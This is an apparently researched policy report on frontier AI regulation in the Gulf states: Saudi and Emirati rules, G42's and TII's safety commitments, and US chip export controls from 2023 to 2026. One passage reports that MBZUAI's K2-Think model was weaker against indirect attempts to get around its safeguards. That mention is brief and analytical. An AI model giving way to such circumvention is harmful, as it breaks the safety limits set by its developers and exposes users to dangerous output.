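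SDAIA opened a consultation on a draft Responsible AI Policy on 3 April 2026 and closed it a month later. The draft covers government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals that develop, use or publish AI applications in Saudi Arabia. It has four risk tiers (critical, high, limited and low). Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) describes requirements for testing, cybersecurity, performance monitoring, registration of certain applications and audits of high-risk systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*, each organisation would also have to document incidents, appoint someone to evaluate its systems and set up an AI office that reports to SDAIA.

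This draft is the closest thing to frontier regulation in the Gulf states' own rules. But its tiers classify AI systems in general, and neither summary mentions a separate category for the most capable models or a penalty for breaking the rules. Organisations would keep incident records internally, and their AI offices might report serious cases to SDAIA, though the summaries describe only a general duty to report to it.

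It is unclear whether SDAIA has adopted the policy. In July, DGA Group listed it among documents already issued, while labelling several others as drafts. In August, Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* still showed SDAIA as processing the consultation. Adoption would not necessarily make the policy enforceable because, according to Access Partnership, the draft is not an AI-specific law.

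Saudi Arabia's binding rules that matter for frontier models are in cybersecurity. The National Cybersecurity Authority enforces controls that, according to CMS, apply to the AI systems of the organisations it regulates, including their development and monitoring. These controls could help protect model weights, although they were written for computer systems in general.

### The draft Global AI Hub Law

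The one Saudi bill with "AI" in its title is about whose law applies in a data centre. The telecoms regulator published the draft in April 2025 to attract foreign governments and companies that want to keep data in the kingdom under legal systems they know. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub serves only a foreign government, under that country's law and a bilateral agreement.
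- In an extended hub, an operator hosts data for itself or its subscribers. This also requires an agreement between the two states, and the foreign state's law governs the services.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi company hosts foreign customers' content under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved. No bilateral agreement is necessarily required.

The draft contains no rules on model safety, and CMS says Saudi Arabia has not enacted it. If Saudi Arabia did, the hubs could complicate a later frontier AI law, because legislators would have to decide whether its safety rules applied inside a hub or whether the foreign law replaced them. Some European AI rules might apply in a hub under the law of an EU country, but no federal frontier statute would apply in one under US law, because none exists.

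### Qatar

Less information is available about Qatar's domestic AI rules, and no binding Qatari law on frontier models is publicly known. Its recent international commitments are about investment and security. In June 2026 Qatar, the UAE and Bahrain signed a joint statement supporting "pro-innovation" AI regulation, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies for AI.

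In November, Qatar and the UAE joined other members for the signing of the San Francisco Declaration. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that it concerns the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive technology. Its definition of that technology includes software and knowledge, so it could plausibly extend to model weights. However, the declaration covers what countries should protect together, and the reported text does not require developers to test their models.

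### What G42 and TII promised in Seoul

Two Emirati developers have made safety commitments that go beyond their country's laws. In May 2024, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each promised to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company had to define which risks it would consider intolerable and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

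G42 met the deadline with a framework published on 6 February 2025, which sets capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. For example, a model would need stronger safeguards if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. The framework has four levels of protection against misuse and four against the theft of model weights. At the lowest security level, G42 may release a model openly, while the third level requires encryption and more than one person's approval for access. The framework does not yet cover autonomous operation or manipulation, but G42 may add them later.

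On paper, G42's framework compares well with those of larger companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies and finds all nine common elements in G42's framework, including conditions for halting development. According to METR's table, only five other companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%), and the median was 18%. G42's framework is still far from what the graders would expect of a high-risk industry.

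Both assessments have ties to organisations that helped G42 write its framework, which weakens them. Stelling and colleagues disclose that they work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped, as did METR. Both studies also assess only written commitments, so they cannot establish whether G42 keeps them.

G42's first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes one committee that must approve frontier and other sensitive uses before deployment, and another that can halt a project in extreme cases. The top oversight council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had done little work by October 2025. Many of the 23 initiatives in the company's policy were under way, and the rest were scheduled. So G42 had built at least part of the structure it promised. It has also promised independent audits, which would be stronger evidence than its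 own account. G42's models are not known to be at the frontier, so its strictest safeguards may not have had a real test.

TII signed a promise to publish a framework but has not done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists TII, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among six signatories that still had none. TII may consider its models too small to need a framework, but nothing suggests that it has withdrawn its promise. Faisal Al Bannai, who oversees TII, has called for independent safety reviews of frontier models.

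When TII signed the pledge, its chief executive said the institute was committed to open-source models, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). That commitment also changes what protecting weights means for TII, because a developer cannot protect weights from theft or take them back once it has published them. The main security decision therefore comes before release, and a published framework would show what TII checks beforehand.

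Much still depends on a developer's own choices, as at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which was not among the original Seoul signatories. *K2-Think* (2025) gives the university's reasoning model an overall safety score of 0.75 out of 1. The model refused harmful requests well but was weaker against indirect attempts to get around its safeguards. The developers wrote that their "publicly deployed" system needed thorough improvement. They deserve credit for publishing this, but no Emirati frontier law required them to run the tests or fix the problem before release.

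### How the EU, California and the US government compare

The EU and California have made safety frameworks like G42's part of a legal system. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and, METR explains, define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

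The UAE has no known legal means of holding G42 to its published promises. California has one for large frontier developers in SB 53, which requires them to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

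These laws also affect the Gulf indirectly. OpenAI, the expected user of Stargate UAE, is a California company that sells its models in Europe, so its duties as a developer still apply when it runs a model on chips in Abu Dhabi. The lack of local regulation therefore matters most for models that Gulf companies train themselves.

The US government has no comparable statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*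 (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

The US government can stop a model, which no Gulf authority is known to have done. But a Gulf government would have difficulty copying the American system, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

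### Do the UAE and Saudi Arabia lack frontier regulation?

As of early December 2026, yes. Neither state is known to have any of the five elements as a binding rule for frontier models.

| Element | UAE | Saudi Arabia | G42's voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | No legal category for frontier models | No legal category; four general risk tiers in the Responsible AI Policy | Models that reach biological or cyber thresholds |
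| Required testing | None known | None binding; testing and audits in the Responsible AI Policy | Evaluations throughout a model's life |
| Incident reporting | No known duty for frontier models | Internal procedures only | Internal investigation |
| Security of weights | No specific rule; a general cybercrime law | General cybersecurity controls for regulated organisations | Four levels of protection |
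| Enforcer | Federal authority with no known powers over private developers | SDAIA, mainly through data protection law | G42's own governance bodies |

Security comes closest to an exception. Besides the general laws in the table, US chip export conditions require Gulf buyers to guard their data centres, which also gives the models inside some protection. But the United States sets those conditions, and they apply because the data centres contain the exported chips.

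Because these governments have such close ties to their AI companies, an instruction from the leadership could probably stop a release without a law, and faster than a European investigation could. This would help in an emergency if officials knew about the danger, but they have no regular way to find out because no rule requires the developer to run particular tests or report the results. The officials who would have to stop a release also want the company to succeed, and outsiders cannot check how they weigh the danger against that success.

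## US chip restrictions from 2023 to 2025 and how the Gulf states responded

Between 2023 and 2025, the US government required licences for chips going to the Gulf, issued them slowly and came close to capping how many chips each country could import. G42 responded by giving up Chinese technology, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated with Washington and promised investment. No Gulf state is known to have passed a frontier AI law in response, but none of the restrictions required one.

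### The 2023 licence requirement

By the end of July 2023, the US government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. Nvidia did not name the countries, according to IET's *US extends AI chip export restrictions to Middle East nations*. In October, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a general requirement in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November, anyone shipping advanced chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar needed a licence.

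The rule let US officials examine each chip sale to the Gulf and ask for something in return. It was not a ban, since the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed approval for most Gulf buyers.

The main US concern was China. BIS added more countries to the controls because it wanted to keep China from using advanced chips to modernise its military, and companies from "countries of concern" could get around the earlier controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries, according to the Wilson Sonsini law firm's memo *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. A memo from another law firm, Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, describes the added countries as posing a higher risk of diversion to China. US officials also feared that Chinese institutions were renting chips remotely or building data centres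 abroad through shell companies, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025).

### G42's break with Huawei

G42 had much to lose from this suspicion, because Huawei had supplied some of its technology and it had many other business partners in China. Gordon (2023) reported in November 2023 that Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to cut these ties. Weeks later, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company had to choose between the US and China: "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Al-Monitor (2023) reported that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to US chips.

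G42's $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund, then announced that it had sold all its investments in China, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation. G42 sold a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that was worth at least $100 million when G42 bought it. G42 also reportedly removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centres, according to *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025).

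In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board. The deal came with assurances to the US and Emirati governments, which Microsoft had consulted closely. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that, around the same time, G42 promised US lawmakers it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies. The US government granted some chip licences, but only after months of negotiations. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the Microsoft deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

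The restrictions were probably the main cause of this break. US officials had asked for it, Peng named chip access as the reason, and G42 gave up equipment and investments it had already paid for. Microsoft's money and partnership were also an incentive, but they are hard to separate from the chips because export licences were a major part of the investment negotiations.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese holdings had secretly gone to Lunate, a new investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42 and also oversees Lunate, so if the report is right, the holdings stayed under his control after the sale. For preventing diversion, however, Chinese equipment inside a data centre matters more than the shares, because it could give outsiders access.

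The Microsoft deal may also have affected how G42 develops AI. Carnegie Endowment says that the US government and Microsoft saw the deal as encouraging the UAE to adopt security protocols and responsible AI practices under the supervision of a large US company. G42 and Microsoft both signed the Seoul safety commitments a month after the deal. The timing is consistent with Microsoft having influenced G42, but developers without such a deal also signed.

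### Slow licensing in 2024

In the spring of 2024, US officials began to delay large shipments of AI chips to the whole region. For several weeks they had postponed or not answered export applications, including some for customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to *US Is Slowing AI Chip Exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*, a Bloomberg report carried by AJOT. They wanted time to conduct a national security review and develop a strategy for chips abroad, including who would manage and secure the data centres that train AI models. They had not said how long the review would take or defined a "large" shipment, so buyers could not avoid the delay by ordering fewer chips.

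Gulf officials and companies were publicly cooperative, saying they would keep Chinese supply chains separate from American ones or drop Chinese technology altogether if the United States asked. In May 2024, the chief executive of Alat, a Saudi fund for chips and AI, promised to drop Chinese technology if asked. That month, a senior US export control official visited four Gulf states and indicated that cooperation with the UAE was progressing.

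Saudi companies still did business with China, however. Prosperity7, a venture fund of Saudi Aramco, joined a $400 million investment in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models. A person close to the fund told the Financial Times that the Saudis did not want Silicon Valley to dominate the industry. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo also agreed to build a research centre in Riyadh.

The headline of Al-Monitor's *US reportedly slows AI chip exports to Mideast* (2024) connects the slower licences with Saudi Arabia turning to China. But news of Aramco's investment in Zhipu came out a day before news of the delays. The delays had lasted several weeks by then, so Saudi officials may have known about them, but Aramco also had its own reasons to invest, since it was already active in China, its largest customer. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's Kingdom Holding invested in Elon Musk's xAI around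 the same time, so Saudi money was going to both US and Chinese developers.

By October 2024 the Biden administration was discussing caps on chip sales to Gulf countries. "I don't think it's anything new," Peng told reporters, according to Bloomberg Law's *UAE AI Firm's CEO Shrugs Off Possible Cap on Nvidia Chip Sales* (2024).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule divided the world into three tiers:

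- The top tier had 18 close allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy chips with almost no restrictions.
- The middle tier had most of the world, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel. These countries could import a limited amount of computing power.
- The bottom tier had Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS would presume denial of their applications, as before.

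In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. The administration wanted to stop smuggling and raise security standards while the rest of the world used American AI. It also wanted to replace slow negotiations like G42's with a standard procedure.

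The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) gave each middle-tier country an allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s or 13,000 Blackwell Ultras. BIS would presume approval of licence applications up to that total and deny those beyond it.

There were several ways around the country cap, and the table shows each as a number of chips. The H100 figures come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

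| Route | Limit | In H100s | In Blackwell Ultras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer | 1,700 | 450 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 13,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government reached an agreement with the US | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 100,000 | 26,000 |
| Approved local operator ("national validated end user") | About 5.1 billion TPP over two years for each company | 320,000 | 85,000 |
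| Approved operator from the US or a close ally ("universal validated end user") | 7% of the company's controlled chips in any one middle-tier country | No fixed number | No fixed number |

Chips for approved operators did not count towards the country's allocation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). If approved, a company like G42 could therefore have bought over six times as many chips as all ordinary buyers in the UAE together. It would first have had to meet detailed requirements on cybersecurity, staff, suppliers and ownership, and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. BIS could also ask the Emirati government for assurances.

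A US company such as Microsoft could have got a single approval for data centres in most of the world. It would have had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States, and at least 75% in the United States and other top-tier countries combined.

These limits would have constrained Stargate UAE, which G42 and its partners announced later. The first 200 MW, at 253,000 H100-equivalents, is about five times the country cap but would have fitted within one local operator's allowance. The full gigawatt, at 2.02 million, would have exceeded that allowance. To own the whole site within the 7% limit, a US company would have needed about 29 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Only a little over 15 million existed in January 2026, so several companies would have had to share the site.

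The rule also restricted the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless they were less capable than the best open model. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model met the threshold. OpenAI could have run such a model in a secure data centre in Abu Dhabi, but BIS would have reviewed any application to transfer the weights to G42 with a presumption of denial. The control also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US rules, so a Gulf company that trained a closed frontier model at home could have needed US permission to send the weights to another country.

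### Reactions to the tiers

Some analysts thought the rule could help the Gulf states if they were willing to side with the United States. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the rule turned the Microsoft-G42 deal into a general framework (Pasquali, 2025, *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities*). G42 had already made many of the required changes, and Google had a similar agreement with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Winter-Levy added that other countries might see the requirements as a way to extract geopolitical concessions.

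The Emirati government tried to get better terms. In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon spent two days in meetings in Washington and dined with President Trump. One of the main aims of the trip was more access to chips. Three days after the dinner, the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. Adamson argued that the UAE could use the pledge to get the rule withdrawn or its own status changed before companies had to comply in May.

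The UAE had other reasons to invest, though. Its investment fund MGX had joined Microsoft and others in a $100 billion AI infrastructure fund in September 2024, four months before the rule. Such investments can bring profits and stakes in leading companies. The restriction may have made the pledge bigger or earlier, but Emirati investment in American AI would probably have grown even without it.

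The middle tier also included NATO members such as Poland and Greece, and partners such as India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. Countries that considered themselves trusted allies could see their place in it as a demotion. That complaint did not apply to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which had needed licences since 2023. Adamson reports a severe backlash from several governments and technology companies. In February 2025, Brad Smith warned that putting so many countries in the middle tier could have serious consequences (The National, 2025).

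US suppliers criticized the rule more harshly. Oracle called it the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry, and both Oracle and Nvidia lobbied against it. Companies argued that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, but sellers had an interest in fewer restrictions, so their predictions are weak evidence of what buyers would have done. US officials also saw no evidence that China could export advanced chips in large numbers. Supporters of the rule included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the House committee on China.

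### The May 2025 agreements

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised to formally rescind and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, explained the decision at a conference in Riyadh that week, saying the rule had stopped American technology from spreading and had stifled partners such as Saudi Arabia, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. He believed the United States would win the AI race by getting its friends to build on American technology.

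Trump was visiting the Gulf at the time. The US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation, and the UAE presented its plan for the 5 GW campus. US officials had been considering a deal that would let the UAE buy more than a million Nvidia chips, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025). G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. If that was its reported share of about 20%, the national quota was about 500,000 a year. If all of those were Blackwell Ultras, one year's purchases would have been 38 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year country cap.

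Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 chips in Saudi Arabia, the first of several hundred thousand planned over five years. Before the visit, some analysts and industry insiders had expected the kingdom's draft Global AI Hub Law to help it obtain chips restricted by the US, because foreign operators in the hubs would answer to their own countries' laws. But the US licence requirement depended on the chips' destination, so even a hub under US law would have needed a licence for chips on Saudi territory. The draft was also meant to attract foreign data and investment, a purpose that did not depend on US controls.

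The May agreements did not lead to immediate deliveries, because the 2023 licence requirement still applied. Licensing was slow while officials worried about Chinese access to the chips. The Commerce Department also reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The US government could therefore still bargain over chips after removing the Diffusion Rule.

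Microsoft, Oracle and other American companies received approvals for projects in the UAE before G42 did. Smith said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions" for its licences.

### The November 2025 authorisations

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the approvals will promote American dominance in AI. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sale as a core part of Trump's "Compute Diplomacy".

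Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. This was probably easier for Humain than breaking with Huawei was for G42, because Humain was a new company with less existing equipment to replace.

The companies were authorised to buy far fewer chips than they had hoped. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of what it had sought for a single year. Hours before the announcement, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and its authorisation covered about 6% of that (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

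The authorisation was also smaller than what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed G42 as an approved operator, which was about 85,000 Blackwell Ultras over two years. It was smaller even if each authorised "GB300" contained two Blackwell Ultras. G42 might never have won that approval, and the Trump administration could authorise more chips later. Still, a compliant Gulf company could have received more chips under a stricter rule with a clear procedure than under a friendlier policy of case-by-case decisions.

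The UAE welcomed the decision and did not publicly object to the conditions. Its ambassador said the two countries were together setting a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips, data and access (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). This framing meant the government could present security requirements as a joint achievement rather than an American demand.

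By early summer 2026, only a first batch of chips had reached G42, and Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated with the United States, according to Just Security. Humain had received at least some of its Blackwell chips in December 2025.

It is harder to say why the US government approved the sales when it did. The Saudi crown prince was in Washington that week, both states had promised large investments, and the companies had made commitments about Chinese equipment. Just Security also notes that Sheikh Tahnoon had earlier bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The order of events makes it harder to attribute the approvals to security commitments alone, but it does not prove that the purchase affected the decision.

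### Ties with China and smaller AI models

G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, but the UAE maintained economic ties with China. In February 2025, 140 senior Emirati officials visited China to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies. Representatives of Mubadala, a state fund that owns part of G42, joined the visit. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and by Emirati estimates their non-oil trade reached $82 billion in 2023, 34% more than in 2021. Much of that growth came before the Gulf licence requirement, so chip restrictions cannot have caused it.

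Adamson sees a risk that the UAE could eventually side with China if Chinese technology became better. She cites Omran Sharaf, an assistant minister, who said that the countries best able to navigate US-China competition benefit most from the available opportunities. His remark supports the idea that the UAE wants to keep its options open, but he did not say the country planned to switch suppliers. For now, the UAE has accepted exclusive ties with the United States in AI hardware while trading with both countries in most other areas.

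Chip shortages may also have contributed to the Gulf's move away from training frontier models. Just Security suggests that difficulty obtaining advanced AI may be one reason most new Gulf deals apply existing technology to industries such as banking and oil. Faisal Al Bannai, by contrast, attributed the Technology Innovation Institute's smaller models to business needs. Even with more chips, frontier training would have required specialists, and by one estimate only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country.

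## The export rules and deal terms now in force

Exporters can send advanced AI chips to G42 in Abu Dhabi without a licence until 6 April 2027. They need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the same chips to Humain in Riyadh or QAI in Doha. Wherever the chips go, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits the computing power a data centre may provide, without a licence, to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

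That is the position in early December 2026. BIS put the November rule into force before taking public comments. It will accept them until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule afterwards.

### What an exporter has to check

Suppose a server manufacturer sells a Gulf company 100 GB300 racks. They hold 7,200 Blackwell Ultras and, at the rate implied by Humain's October order, need about 17 MW. Before shipping them, the exporter has to answer five questions:

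1. Do US export rules cover the chips? Yes, through the foreign direct product rule.
2. Are the chips powerful enough for the main control? Yes, by a wide margin. The control also covers the servers that contain them.
3. Does the destination require a licence? Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that do, whoever the buyer is. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have been among them since October 2023, and BIS has a separate provision for the UAE.
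4. Is the recipient exempt? Among the three Gulf states, only the UAE has a list of exempt recipients.
5. Who will use the computing power? A large Chinese customer can create a need for a licence even if the recipient is exempt.

### The UAE: an exemption for listed recipients

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners. BIS does not enforce the licence requirement for chips going to other A:5 destinations, but it kept the requirement for the UAE by an explicit exception. Chips going there still need a licence unless the final recipient (the "ultimate consignee") and every end user are government agencies or are listed in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations.

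| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | None |
| MGX | Needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | – |
| All other companies | Needed; BIS presumes approval | – |

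The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or agencies' contractors. An Emirati ministry could import the 100 racks for its own data centre without a licence, but a company owned by the ministry would need one unless BIS had listed it.

The exporter needs no licence if Core42 receives the racks at Stargate UAE and OpenAI uses them, because both companies are on the list. The purchaser and any middleman need not be on the list. But Core42 would need a licence if it later sold ten of the racks to an Emirati bank.

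Exporters also have to check which company in a corporate group takes delivery. BIS extended each US company's approval to all its subsidiaries, but G42's entry includes only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has its own entry. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary constructing the Stargate UAE buildings, is not on the list, so it would be safer for G42 or Core42 to receive the chips.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The US commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within another five days.

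The new country group matters more for other goods than for chips. For example, an American company can now take a drone covered by missile controls to an Emirati trade show without applying for a licence.

In the Federal Register, BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons for the change:

- The UAE has worked with the United States against Iran and the armed groups Iran supports, and it helped during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.
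- It has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024.
- It is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and, by BIS's figure, has invested over $1 trillion in the United States.
- It has its own export controls. BIS also keeps an officer in the country who works with Emirati authorities against smuggling networks.

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to the UAE's growing importance in US strategy towards Iran and to new revenue for American technology companies. None of BIS's reasons concerns how the UAE or its companies govern AI.

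BIS expects the rule to spare exporters only about 50 licence applications a year and estimates the paperwork saving at $950. The rule is worth much more than that to G42, which had waited through months of negotiations for earlier licences. While the exemption lasts, US officials cannot delay a shipment to G42 simply by leaving an application unanswered.

### The deadline of 6 April 2027

When BIS explained the July rule, it said that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to keep their status if they had not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but it did not define the term. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, told EnterpriseAM that the companies might need to move their headquarters, come under a US parent or change their shareholders. Abu Dhabi could move G42's headquarters and still control the company, but it might lose control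 if it had to sell shares to Americans.

Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the companies' status without restructuring them. They could apply through the same procedure as any other company, but would need to do so by about 2 March to be sure of an answer by the deadline.

The regulation is stricter than BIS's explanation of it. A note to the list ends both companies' authorisation on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it makes no exception for a company that has become American. So even a restructured G42 would need BIS to act before it could safely rely on the exemption.

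If G42 lost the exemption, its imports would not necessarily stop, but exporters would have to apply for licences again, with a presumption of approval. The July rule would not make G42 return or switch off the chips it already had. Delays would still hurt Stargate UAE because much of the project is due after the deadline. On the planned schedule, the site will have 450 MW at the start of April, with another 550 MW to come.

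OpenAI and the other American companies on the list have no such deadline. If G42's exemption lapsed, OpenAI could itself import chips for Stargate UAE and install them in G42's buildings. The project could continue, but an American company would own the new chips.

BIS could also end the exemption early. It issued the July rule without a comment period and put it into force the same day, and it could reverse the rule the same way.

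### What the November 2026 rule changed for the UAE

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a new licence requirement for the UAE under the November rule, with an exception for preapproved entities. Legal 500 instead describes the rule as preserving the UAE's favourable treatment from July.

The difference is mostly in legal form. In July, BIS relied on a worldwide licence requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, but enforced that requirement only for some countries, including the UAE. In November it abolished the worldwide requirement, so it needed a new provision that named the UAE. The outcome has not changed for exporters with chips for G42 or for those with chips for an unlisted company.

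The main practical change is the limit on computing for companies from embargoed countries. G42, Core42 and the listed American companies must all follow it, because an exemption from the destination requirement does not override BIS's rules on how the chips may be used.

BIS also repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. As a result, a Gulf company no longer has to consider that control before sending a closed frontier model's weights abroad, though other US controls may still apply.

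The UAE now has more to lose if its companies break the rules. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. For the UAE, a lower status could mean losing its place in A:5.

The UAE's place in the US export-control country groups could become more valuable if it starts designing its own advanced chips. Under the November rule, chip factories anywhere in the world need a US licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight says a designer can qualify as authorized only if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5. An Emirati designer would meet that condition, but a Saudi, Qatari or Israeli one would not.

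### Saudi Arabia: one licence at a time

Saudi Arabia has no exempt recipients, and the Federal Register rule that exempted G42 from the licensing procedure does not mention the country. If Humain orders the 100 racks, the exporter must have a licence that covers both the equipment and Humain. BIS can attach conditions to that licence.

The racks would use about a fifth of Humain's November 2025 allowance of 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, or a tenth if each "GB300" means the two-GPU module.

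How Humain's October 2026 order fits is less clear. Its 27,000 chips are below the allowance of 35,000 GB300 "equivalents", but 21,000 are from Nvidia's more powerful Vera Rubin generation, and each of those may count as more than one GB300. Humain had also already received some Blackwell chips. The order may depend on a later licence that neither government has announced.

A licence is less secure than the UAE's standing exemption. Park told EnterpriseAM that the US government can revoke a licence for a particular product or user, and that it "may be ephemeral". A data centre takes years to build and pay for, so Humain has to commit money to substations and buildings before it knows whether it can get enough American chips.

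American companies need licences in Saudi Arabia as well. xAI can import chips into the UAE without a licence, but it needs one for the 500 MW Saudi data centre it plans with Humain. The rules are looser for American companies such as xAI in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even though BIS added those countries to the licence requirement in November because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Recipients there with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. BIS did not extend that exemption to Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

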